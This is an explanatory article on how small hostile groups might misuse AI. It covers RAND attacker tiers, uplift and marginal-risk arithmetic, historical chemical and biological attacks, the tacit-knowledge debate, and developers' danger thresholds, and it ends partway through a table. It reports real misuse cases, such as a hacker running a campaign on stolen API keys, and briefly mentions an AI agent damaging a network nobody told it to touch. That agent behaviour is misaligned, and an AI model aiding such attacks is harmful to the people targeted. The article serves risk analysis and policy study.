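# Misuse of AI by small hostile groups, and the evidence on which pathways are realistic

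## Who small hostile actors are and how misuse risk is described

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The term excludes harm from error, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot, and harm from the system's own actions, such as an AI agent damaging a network that nobody told it to touch. Governments, companies and individuals can all misuse AI. Small hostile actors are individuals, cells and criminal groups that intend harm but lack a state's staff, money and protection.

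Analysts worry about small hostile actors because people who want to do large-scale harm have usually needed help from others, such as programmers, chemists or engineers. A general-purpose AI model can supply some of that knowledge and labour for the price of a subscription. Analysts disagree about how much of this help AI can replace, even in hacking, where there is the most evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It leaves open whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall, because cause and effect are difficult to establish.

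### The actors and their resources

The simplest case is a lone individual with savings, spare time and skills learned from a job or hobby. A small cell adds a few more people and perhaps one specialist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) scores hostile actors on six attributes. It separates clusters of up to four people who share every task from groups of roughly four to twelve under an informal leader.

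Unlike both of these, a criminal crew has an income. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and the report covers operations that the company disrupted on its own service. The politically motivated hacker, or hacktivist, wants to gain publicity or damage an opponent and may work with almost no money. The same report describes a single French-speaking hacker who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026.

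These labels describe actors' motives better than their means. Means are usually measured on a scale of five "operational capacities" that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the scale unchanged. Each tier gives a rough upper limit on the resources one operation can use.

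| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
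| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
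| 5. Top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | The most capable states, on a handful of targets |

Small hostile actors fall in the first three tiers. The second tier, one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, is a convenient example of a serious individual. A state operation in the fourth tier has a thousand times that budget and around a thousand times the labour, with 100 people working for a year compared with one person working for perhaps a month. It also has things that money does not readily buy, including the ability to intercept communications and legal cover, whereas someone in the second tier has to worry about arrest.

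RAND calls the scale a simplification. The tiers mark thresholds along a continuum, each tier includes the capacities of those below it, and a tier's definition takes precedence over its title. The third tier is the most mixed, since it includes both a group of ten professional hackers and a single angry employee who has far less skill and money but already has insider access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same.

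A greater difficulty is that the scale measures cyber operations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, could use it with little change to describe attackers in their risk models, but a hostile biologist with no knowledge of computer security would rank very low on it. Even within hacking, the same attacker can fall into different tiers for people, money and time. In a survey of developers' safety policies, Zhang quotes one from the AI company Magic that describes a hypothetical talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. That person belongs to the second tier by headcount and the third by budget.

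Skill is just as hard to define. A novice is someone with little or no training in the relevant field, but the policies in Zhang's survey set different thresholds. OpenAI describes a novice as having a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The Emirati company G42 describes someone with only introductory experience of biology, and Amazon describes someone who is not an expert in the subject, which could include almost anyone. A finding that AI "helps novices" therefore means little unless the reader knows how much training those novices had.

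Anthropic comes close to the view that AI has already made the tiers obsolete. Its investigators write that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual operators, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to organise AI systems into a working operation, rather than in technical skill.

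This is good evidence that a tier-two hacker can now do some things that used to take a tier-three team, but weaker evidence that small actors are catching up with larger ones in general. Anthropic chose the cases in its threat report because they were the most notable and novel it had found, so they show what a small actor can do but give little indication of how many do it. The claim also concerns hacking, which is done almost entirely on a computer, and AI does not give anyone a laboratory, a supply of materials or a government's protection.

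### Where a small group might want AI

Four areas of capability recur in risk analyses, though not every list has all of them.

A small group might want AI to find weaknesses to hack and write software that its members could not produce themselves, or not quickly enough. It might want the explanations and troubleshooting in biology and chemistry that a trained colleague would otherwise provide. It might also use AI to deceive people, for fraud or political persuasion, because one person with a model can hold many convincing conversations at once, including in languages that person does not speak. A group with no engineer might want help with design and software for weapons such as armed drones.

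Cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse dominate the literature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, describes AI-enabled cyberattacks as already under way, but says only that AI could help non-experts make existing chemical and biological weapons and experts make new ones. This difference fairly reflects the evidence in the two fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has headings under malicious use for manipulation and the criminal use of AI-generated content. Conventional weapons appear less often, but Anthropic includes their development among the seven areas of harm in which it disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026.

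### Pathways, bottlenecks and access routes

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what route and with what resources. Its central part is the pathway, the series of broad stages from an actor's intent to the harm itself. For a fraud, the stages might be finding victims, winning their trust, receiving the money and keeping it. A bottleneck is a stage at which most attempts fail, often because the actor lacks tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

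AI that performs an easy stage of a pathway perfectly can raise the chance of success less than AI that helps modestly at the bottleneck. Suppose 80% of actors pass the first of three stages, 50% of those pass the second, and 5% of those pass the third. Then 2% complete the pathway (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05). If AI got every actor through the first stage, that figure would rise only to 2.5%. If AI instead raised the pass rate at the third stage from 5% to 10%, it would double to 4%.

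The access route is how the actor gets to use a model, which can be through an ordinary account, a reseller, a stolen key or a downloaded copy. The French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from paying customers, so someone else paid for the AI. Developers try to limit misuse through safeguards, which include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account and monitoring what they do with it.

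Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that running a model on one's own hardware keeps data private, which hospitals and banks may need, but that this privacy also makes misuse harder to monitor.

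### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better an actor does with AI than with the tools available without it. The two ways to express it can give very different impressions of the same result. Let *p₁* be the success rate with AI and *p₀* the success rate without it.

- Absolute uplift = *p₁* − *p₀*
- Relative uplift = *p₁* / *p₀*

In the imaginary pathway above, AI raised the chance of success from 2% to 4%. The absolute uplift is two percentage points, and the relative uplift is a factor of two. Readers who are told only that the risk doubled can't tell that 96% of attempts still fail. If they are told only about the two-point rise, they can't tell that success has become twice as likely. A rise from 40% to 80% is also a doubling, but it adds 40 points, and most attempts then succeed.

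Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for the ratio as the main measure. A value of 1 means AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with AI. They add that the ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. Its weakness is that it becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it. They would treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a novel capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

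That rule makes sense if unaided success is impossible, but in an experiment success may only be rare. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The infinite ratio could then come from the small sample. It therefore helps to have both figures along with the raw counts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting effects in their original units as well as in standardised form, with a range of uncertainty.

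The same paper documents how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". RAND researchers have applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no human. Anthropic's threat investigators use it to mean the additional harm that an attacker caused by using AI, judged by speed, scale and depth. They estimate this from case files, with no control group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and proposes measuring success at several points along a task instead of relying on one final score.

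Marginal risk, a related idea, is the risk that a model adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. Suppose people succeed at some harmful task 2% of the time with a search engine, 3.5% of the time with the AI models already on the market, and 4% of the time with a new one. The new model's uplift over the search engine is two percentage points, but its marginal contribution to the success rate is only half a point, because existing models already provided the other 1.5.

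Developers of open-weight models have a stake in this comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the reasoning that a release adds little risk if it only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities. It also concedes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines, and that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, since others can modify the model afterwards.

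Marginal risk can also mislead when the baseline moves. If four successive models each add half a percentage point to the success rate, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 4%. Marginal risk is suited to deciding whether to release a particular model, but the older baseline is better for judging how dangerous the world has become. Zhang makes a similar complaint about comparisons between developers that assume different adversaries, since each ends up "measuring a delta against a different zero".

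### Possible and realistic pathways

A possible pathway is realistic only if some actor is willing to follow it, has access to a capable enough model, and can get past every bottleneck that remains after the AI has helped. RAND used a similar test to estimate which attacks each tier of attacker could carry out. Its experts had to judge together whether the opening would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and danger.

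Willingness is the easiest of these to overlook, because tests of AI models cannot measure it. Most people with the skill to cause serious harm do not want to. Many who want to cause it lack the skill, the patience or both, and AI mainly affects this group. The danger depends as much on how many such people there are and how often they try as on the model. Murray and colleagues therefore treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and calculate risk from the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

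How much the rise from 2% to 4% matters depends on how many groups try and how much harm a success would do. If twenty groups a year each make one attempt, the expected number of successes rises from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. If one group tries each decade, it rises from one in 500 years to one in 250. That second increase hardly matters for a fraud that costs each victim a few hundred dollars, but it might matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands. This is why analysts spend so much effort on biological pathways that few people have ever attempted.

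Developers sometimes act on the mere possibility of misuse. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The International AI Safety Report was more reserved about what is realistic. As the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises it, AI can reduce some barriers to making such weapons, but the practical obstacles to producing them leave substantial uncertainty about how much the real-world risk has grown.

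## What small groups attempted before AI and what stopped them

Analysts know about these practical obstacles mainly from three cases that predate today's AI models. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the public with chemical and biological weapons. In 2001 letters containing anthrax went through the American post. AI could have supplied information if that was what the attackers mostly lacked, but it would have helped them much less if they mostly lacked practical skill and a working organisation.

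### Three cases

The Rajneeshees followed Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian spiritual teacher who moved to a ranch in rural Oregon in 1981. Within two years the commune had roughly 7,000 residents (Abbott, *Rajneeshees*), and followers' money paid for its growth. Its leaders wanted to take over the county government in the November 1984 elections but did not have the votes, so they spent about $1 million bringing in homeless people to register as voters (Redmond Spokesman, *Offbeat Oregon Part 3*). *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) estimates that even if the scheme had worked, the commune would have had about 5,500 votes against 14,000.

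A few of the leaders therefore planned to make their opponents too ill to vote. A licensed nurse who ran the commune's clinics led the work, and most of her staff didn't know about it. That autumn the group contaminated food at ten restaurants with a common food-poisoning bacterium, in what Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* calls a "trial run". Health investigators counted 751 infected people (*A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, 1997), and nobody died.

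The attack needed little money and few people, but it did not come close to its political aim. Even if all 751 victims had been opposing voters, they would have made up less than a tenth of the gap. The commune withdrew its candidates and never carried out the larger poisoning. Turner and colleagues attribute this partly to closer attention from health officials and partly to the difficulty of repeating the attack.

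Aum Shinrikyo barely fits the category of a small hostile group. At its peak it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. US Senate investigators put its assets at more than $1 billion (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). That is a thousand times the budget RAND's scale gives a single operation by a criminal syndicate, although Aum spent only part of its wealth on weapons. The cult recruited scientists from Japan's leading universities. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the government.

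Of Aum's chemical and biological weapons, only the chemical ones killed people. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13, with a fourteenth victim dying in 2020. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, puts the number of injured in Tokyo at more than 5,800, counting those who received state compensation. The cult also tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed with both.

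Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, traces the program's failure to obstacles at several stages, from acquiring a suitable agent to delivering it. He also blames the cult itself, whose paranoia, fantasies and occasional violence made it a bad place for scientific judgement. Aum did much better at avoiding the authorities. The Japanese police failed to connect it to its earlier crimes, and a senior American law enforcement official told Senate investigators that before the Tokyo attack "they weren't on our radar screen."

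The contrast between Aum's chemistry and its biology has shaped much of the later debate. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed both programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

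The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department formally concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a senior biodefence researcher at an Army institute, so he had years of specialist training and access to a government-funded laboratory. On RAND's scale he would count as an insider. He killed himself in 2008, just before a grand jury was due to indict him, and no court tested the evidence or established a motive.

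Some experts still doubt the finding. KUNC (2011) reported that a National Academies panel concluded the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and rejected the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary skill. The panel did not consider whether he was guilty. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reported that Congress's audit office later criticised the genetic tests linking the letters to his laboratory. These doubts are more about who carried out the attack than about how much skill it required. The panel's objection was that other people also had the specialised knowledge, and nobody has made a good case that the sender was a novice.

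The letters also show how well secrecy can work for someone acting alone. The FBI's inquiry lasted seven years and cost $100 million, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2011), and investigators interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. A lone insider has far fewer people who might expose him than a cult, whose defectors, suppliers and neighbours may talk.

### The case for tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has made the fullest argument that a lack of information is not what stops such groups. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that having the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon. Her 2014 book of the same name added interviews with scientists who had worked in those programmes. She argues that specialised knowledge is unusually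 important because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive written instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were trained and had the backing of a state, but they could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site, which brought the total to five.

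Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge includes more than laboratory tips. Individuals develop skills they may not know they have, and pass them on by working next to someone for a long time. A team also develops knowledge that no member fully has, and most of it is lost when the team splits up. An organisation's working habits can help people learn or prevent it. Hostile groups are at a disadvantage in all three respects because they usually start with little expertise, and because the precautions that hide them from the police also make it harder for their members to learn.

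She applies the same reasoning to AI. A model's instructions are still written information. A novice cannot tell which of them are wrong, and even correct ones do not give anyone laboratory skill. She also complains that assessments tend to stop at the design of a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can undo the earlier work.

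Since the 1980s, people have predicted that various new technologies would put biological weapons within an amateur's reach. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* disputed this claim for synthetic biology well before the current worry about AI. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an official American commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred. These failed predictions do not prove that current warnings about AI are wrong, but they are a reason to ask how AI differs from the earlier technologies.

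### The self-taught attacker

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the need for tacit knowledge is no longer a reliable safeguard. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo's government quarter in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, but he taught himself difficult chemistry from sources he found on the internet and took the project from first idea to finished bomb.

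His notes show that following instructions was not enough. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with one unexpected problem after another. This looks very much like the practical know-how that is supposed to require a teacher, and he acquired it without one. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

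They also argue that "tacit knowledge" is a loose name for several separate abilities, and that a person or an AI model can put much of it into words. To test this, they discussed a virology task with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that such models could already help a motivated person towards a biological weapon, though they accept that some groups lack access to a suitable laboratory. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* includes a passage they wrote with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in which they say that such barriers are falling.

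Breivik's case disproves the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, that nobody can learn dangerous technical work without an apprenticeship. He succeeded without even the training that Danzig thought a chemist would need. But his work was in chemistry, where Aum also succeeded, and its complexity doesn't show that the same is possible in biology. Work with living organisms may be less predictable than a long and complicated chemical procedure, even when it involves fewer steps. His is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people started on the same course and gave up.

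The dialogues with AI models are weaker evidence than the Breivik case. They show that the models could write good advice, but nobody tried that advice in a laboratory, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects the trouble to begin. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work with AI test her claim more directly. Her point about errors that a novice cannot spot depends on how often models make them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this point will probably become outdated sooner than her point about practice.

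Her evidence also has a gap, because most of it comes from states that wanted to manufacture weapons on a military scale, and a small group can aim much lower. The Rajneeshees' nurse had no weapons programme to learn from, yet her group made hundreds of people ill. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he killed people with anthrax on his own, although he had spent years learning at a large institution. Working alone also removes some organisational problems, such as having to obey a leader like Asahara, though it left Breivik without colleagues to learn from.

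Researchers disagree about why there have been so few attacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that attacks are difficult. If Brent and McKelvey are right that a determined person could already learn the work from written sources, there must have been very few determined people. Both explanations fit the record but have different implications for AI. If few people want to carry out an attack, better advice will change little until one of them comes along, and then it may change a lot. If many want to and fail, AI's effect depends on whether it helps with the step that stops them.

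The cases suggest that more ambitious attacks are harder to carry out. A nurse with a small clinic could manage a crude poisoning, but a billion-dollar cult with its own scientists could not produce a biological weapon for killing on a large scale.

### Simpler attacks

Because of this pattern, some analysts think AI will matter most for attacks that need no exotic weapon. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues this in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. He writes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and that many of their attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics. Better access to information could correct both problems. He thinks AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected this more likely danger.

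The evidence supports Brobst's view of what is likely. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks on record, or about one in 5,000. If AI raised the success rate of the other 4,999 by one percentage point, about 50 more attacks would succeed. Breivik's case shows how deadly simpler means can be. His painstakingly made bomb killed eight people, and he then shot 69 others dead.

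His evidence that information makes attacks deadlier is weaker. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five dead, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Boston bombers had written instructions, and the Oklahoma City bombers drew partly on military training, which provides as much practice as information. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while the Paris attackers were a much larger team backed by the Islamic State. AI can help plan an attack more easily than it can recruit trusted accomplices.

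Brobst gives no figures for how often incompetence causes failure, or how often advice would have fixed it. His argument is still a useful correction to a literature that devotes so much attention to biology. The biological danger remains important because a contagious disease, unlike a conventional attack, can spread to people the attacker never came near.

### What so few cases can show

The historical record is extremely short. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists the anthrax letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. If such attacks happen at random and at a constant rate, one success in 42 years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one every eight years to one in more than 1,600 years. Any forecast that starts from this history is subject to that uncertainty,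 including GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which combines past cases with expert judgement.

The record is also incomplete, because a group that fails in secret has good reason to keep quiet. Even successful attacks can go unrecognised. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed the 1984 outbreak on poor food handling, and months passed before anyone publicly accused the Rajneeshees. If many more groups have tried and failed than anyone knows, the old obstacles were harder to overcome than they appear, and more people are willing to attempt such attacks.

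One can only guess what AI would have done for these groups. The Rajneeshees had enough expertise for what they did, but had no way to make up thousands of votes. Ivins, if he was the sender, was an expert himself. Aum's biological attacks failed even though it had scientists to consult at any hour, much as a person today can consult a model. A model might have caught some of the scientists' mistakes, but that would have helped only if Asahara had listened. Someone like Breivik, who works alone and has plenty of time but nobody to ask, has the most to gain from AI.

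## How analysts model a misuse pathway and set danger thresholds

Threat models turn guesses like these into claims that other people can dispute. The analyst names an actor and a harm, divides the pathway between them into broad stages, estimates how many attempts fail at each stage, and considers where AI would change those estimates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from first idea to release, and OpenAI tests its models on all five. Developers use threat models to decide in advance how capable an AI system can become before it needs stronger safeguards. They publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks.

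### The arithmetic of stages

Suppose a pathway has three stages, and an actor has a 0.5 chance of passing the first, 0.1 of passing the second and 0.2 of passing the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. If AI raises the chance of passing the second stage to 0.4, the overall chance becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance. The bottleneck deserves attention because its chance of success has the most room to rise. Perfect help there would raise the overall chance to 10%, compared with 2% at the first stage and 5% at the third.

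If the actor has no chance at the third stage, the overall chance of success is zero however much AI helps with the other two. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in effect puts most small groups' chances at the practical stages of a biological pathway close to zero. If the chance at the third stage were one in a thousand instead of zero, the same AI help at the second would raise the overall chance from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000. Analysts can seldom tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from zero, but the difference is important for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.

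### Where the multiplication misleads

The 1% figure is the chance of success for a single attempt. An actor who can retry after each failure has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 4%, ten attempts give a 34% chance. Retrying a single stage can also help as much as AI does. Five independent tries at a stage with a 10% chance of success give a 41% chance of passing it, slightly better than the 40% chance with AI in the example.

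Real attempts are rarely independent, because someone who has misunderstood the task will probably make the same mistake again. Each failure also costs money and may attract attention. Analysts therefore have to state in a threat model how many attempts the actor can make.

Multiplying the stages' pass rates also goes wrong when the same actors tend to pass every stage. Suppose one actor in ten has the skill to pass two hard stages, and the other nine would fail both. Each stage has a pass rate of 10%, so multiplying gives 1%, but 10% of the actors get through both. To avoid this error, the analyst has to use each stage's pass rate among the actors who passed the earlier stages.

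Even then, help at one stage can change the pass rate at the next. The 4% total assumes that people who pass the second stage because of AI do as well at the third as those who passed unaided. If they are only half as likely to pass it, the total is 2.5%. One AI model may also help at several stages. If it raises the chance of passing each of the three stages by half, the total rises from 1% to 3.4%, nearly as much as when it quadruples the chance at the bottleneck. A developer who tested each stage separately might not find any of these smaller increases alarming.

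### Records of past attacks

Cybersecurity analysts can base the stages of a pathway on experience. The Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and defenders try to stop the attack at one of them. Murray and colleagues divide the attacks they model into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of tactics that attackers have used in real incidents. They can then use threat intelligence, case histories and expert review to estimate how attackers would fare without AI.

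Zhang points out that both frameworks help investigators make sense of an incident after it has happened, but a developer about to release a model has to think about people who have not yet acted. The fields also differ greatly in how much evidence they have. Zhang can use a report by the security firm Mandiant to find out how long hackers stay inside a network before someone notices. The report draws on about 500,000 hours of investigations and gives a median of 14 days for 2025. The source for how long terrorists spend planning is a collection of 1,360 American cases from 1980 to 2016, only 272 of which have usable dates, and Zhang has to use it as a proxy for chemical and biological attacks.

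No group has carried out a biological attack that killed thousands of people, so analysts piece together the pathway to one from laboratory practice, old state programmes and failures such as Aum Shinrikyo's. They may get the stages wrong, as well as the chances of passing them. OpenAI treats past deployments as an important source of evidence about existing risks, but expects that it may also need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

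### The thresholds that developers set

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and the practice became established at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. As of 21 April 2026, Zhang had found twelve developers that had published one. The frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer will strengthen its safeguards or restrict who can use it.

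OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five conditions. A plausible causal pathway must link the capability to a harm, and there must be a way to measure how close a model is to enabling that harm. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new", which means that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. Harm from a weapon that states have had for decades can be net new if AI would put the weapon within a novice's reach.

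These conditions exclude much of what small hostile actors do. A single fraud falls far short of the required severity, as do the shootings and bombings that Brobst thinks AI companies neglect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

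OpenAI defines two levels for the capabilities that remain. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing kind of risk and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development. In biology and chemistry, a High model meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention.

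The hacking thresholds depend more on how much the model can do alone. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The Preparedness Framework does not specify who would benefit from High capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, repeats most of the wording but adds that "small organizations" would benefit. It also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

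An amateur with access to a Critical hacking model could launch attacks that once required experts, so the attacker's own skill matters much less. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, without saying what those would be. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

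Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in December. The policy sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of such experts worldwide.

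Only the first of these thresholds concerns most small groups. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team has a larger budget than RAND's third tier and resembles Aum Shinrikyo more than a lone attacker. The policy has no threshold for hacking, even though the evidence of misuse is strongest there. Anthropic presents the policy as a response to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and deals with other concerns separately. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, so a developer can act on a danger even when its policy sets no threshold for it.

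OpenAI measures how much its models help novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Fixing the date keeps each baseline from moving, but because the two dates differ, the companies could report different amounts of uplift for equally capable models.

### Vague descriptions of the attacker

The frameworks also differ in the attackers they describe. The table gives the wording of the current Anthropic and OpenAI policies, and Zhang's quotations from Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 and Meta's of April 2026.

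| Developer | Actors in chemical and biological misuse | Actors in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" for new weapons | No hacking threshold |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors; an expert for new threats | "Unilateral actors", at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
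| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | None, but a comparison with work that takes expert teams a month or more |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Zhang objects to labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" because nobody can test a model against them. Several developers promise to test their models as a realistic adversary would use them, but an outsider cannot judge whether they have done so without knowing that adversary's skill, money and time.

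A model's test result depends on how many tries it gets. Testers often count a task as solved if any one of several tries succeeds, and Zhang asks whether five tries or 100 better reflect an attacker's resources. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent tries, it has a 23% chance of solving the task within five tries and a more than 99% chance within 100. Allowing 100 tries may be fair for hacking, where a failed try can take little time or money, but it would be far too generous for laboratory work in which every failure wastes weeks.

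To make descriptions comparable, Zhang proposes rating each actor separately on six attributes. All have five tiers except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
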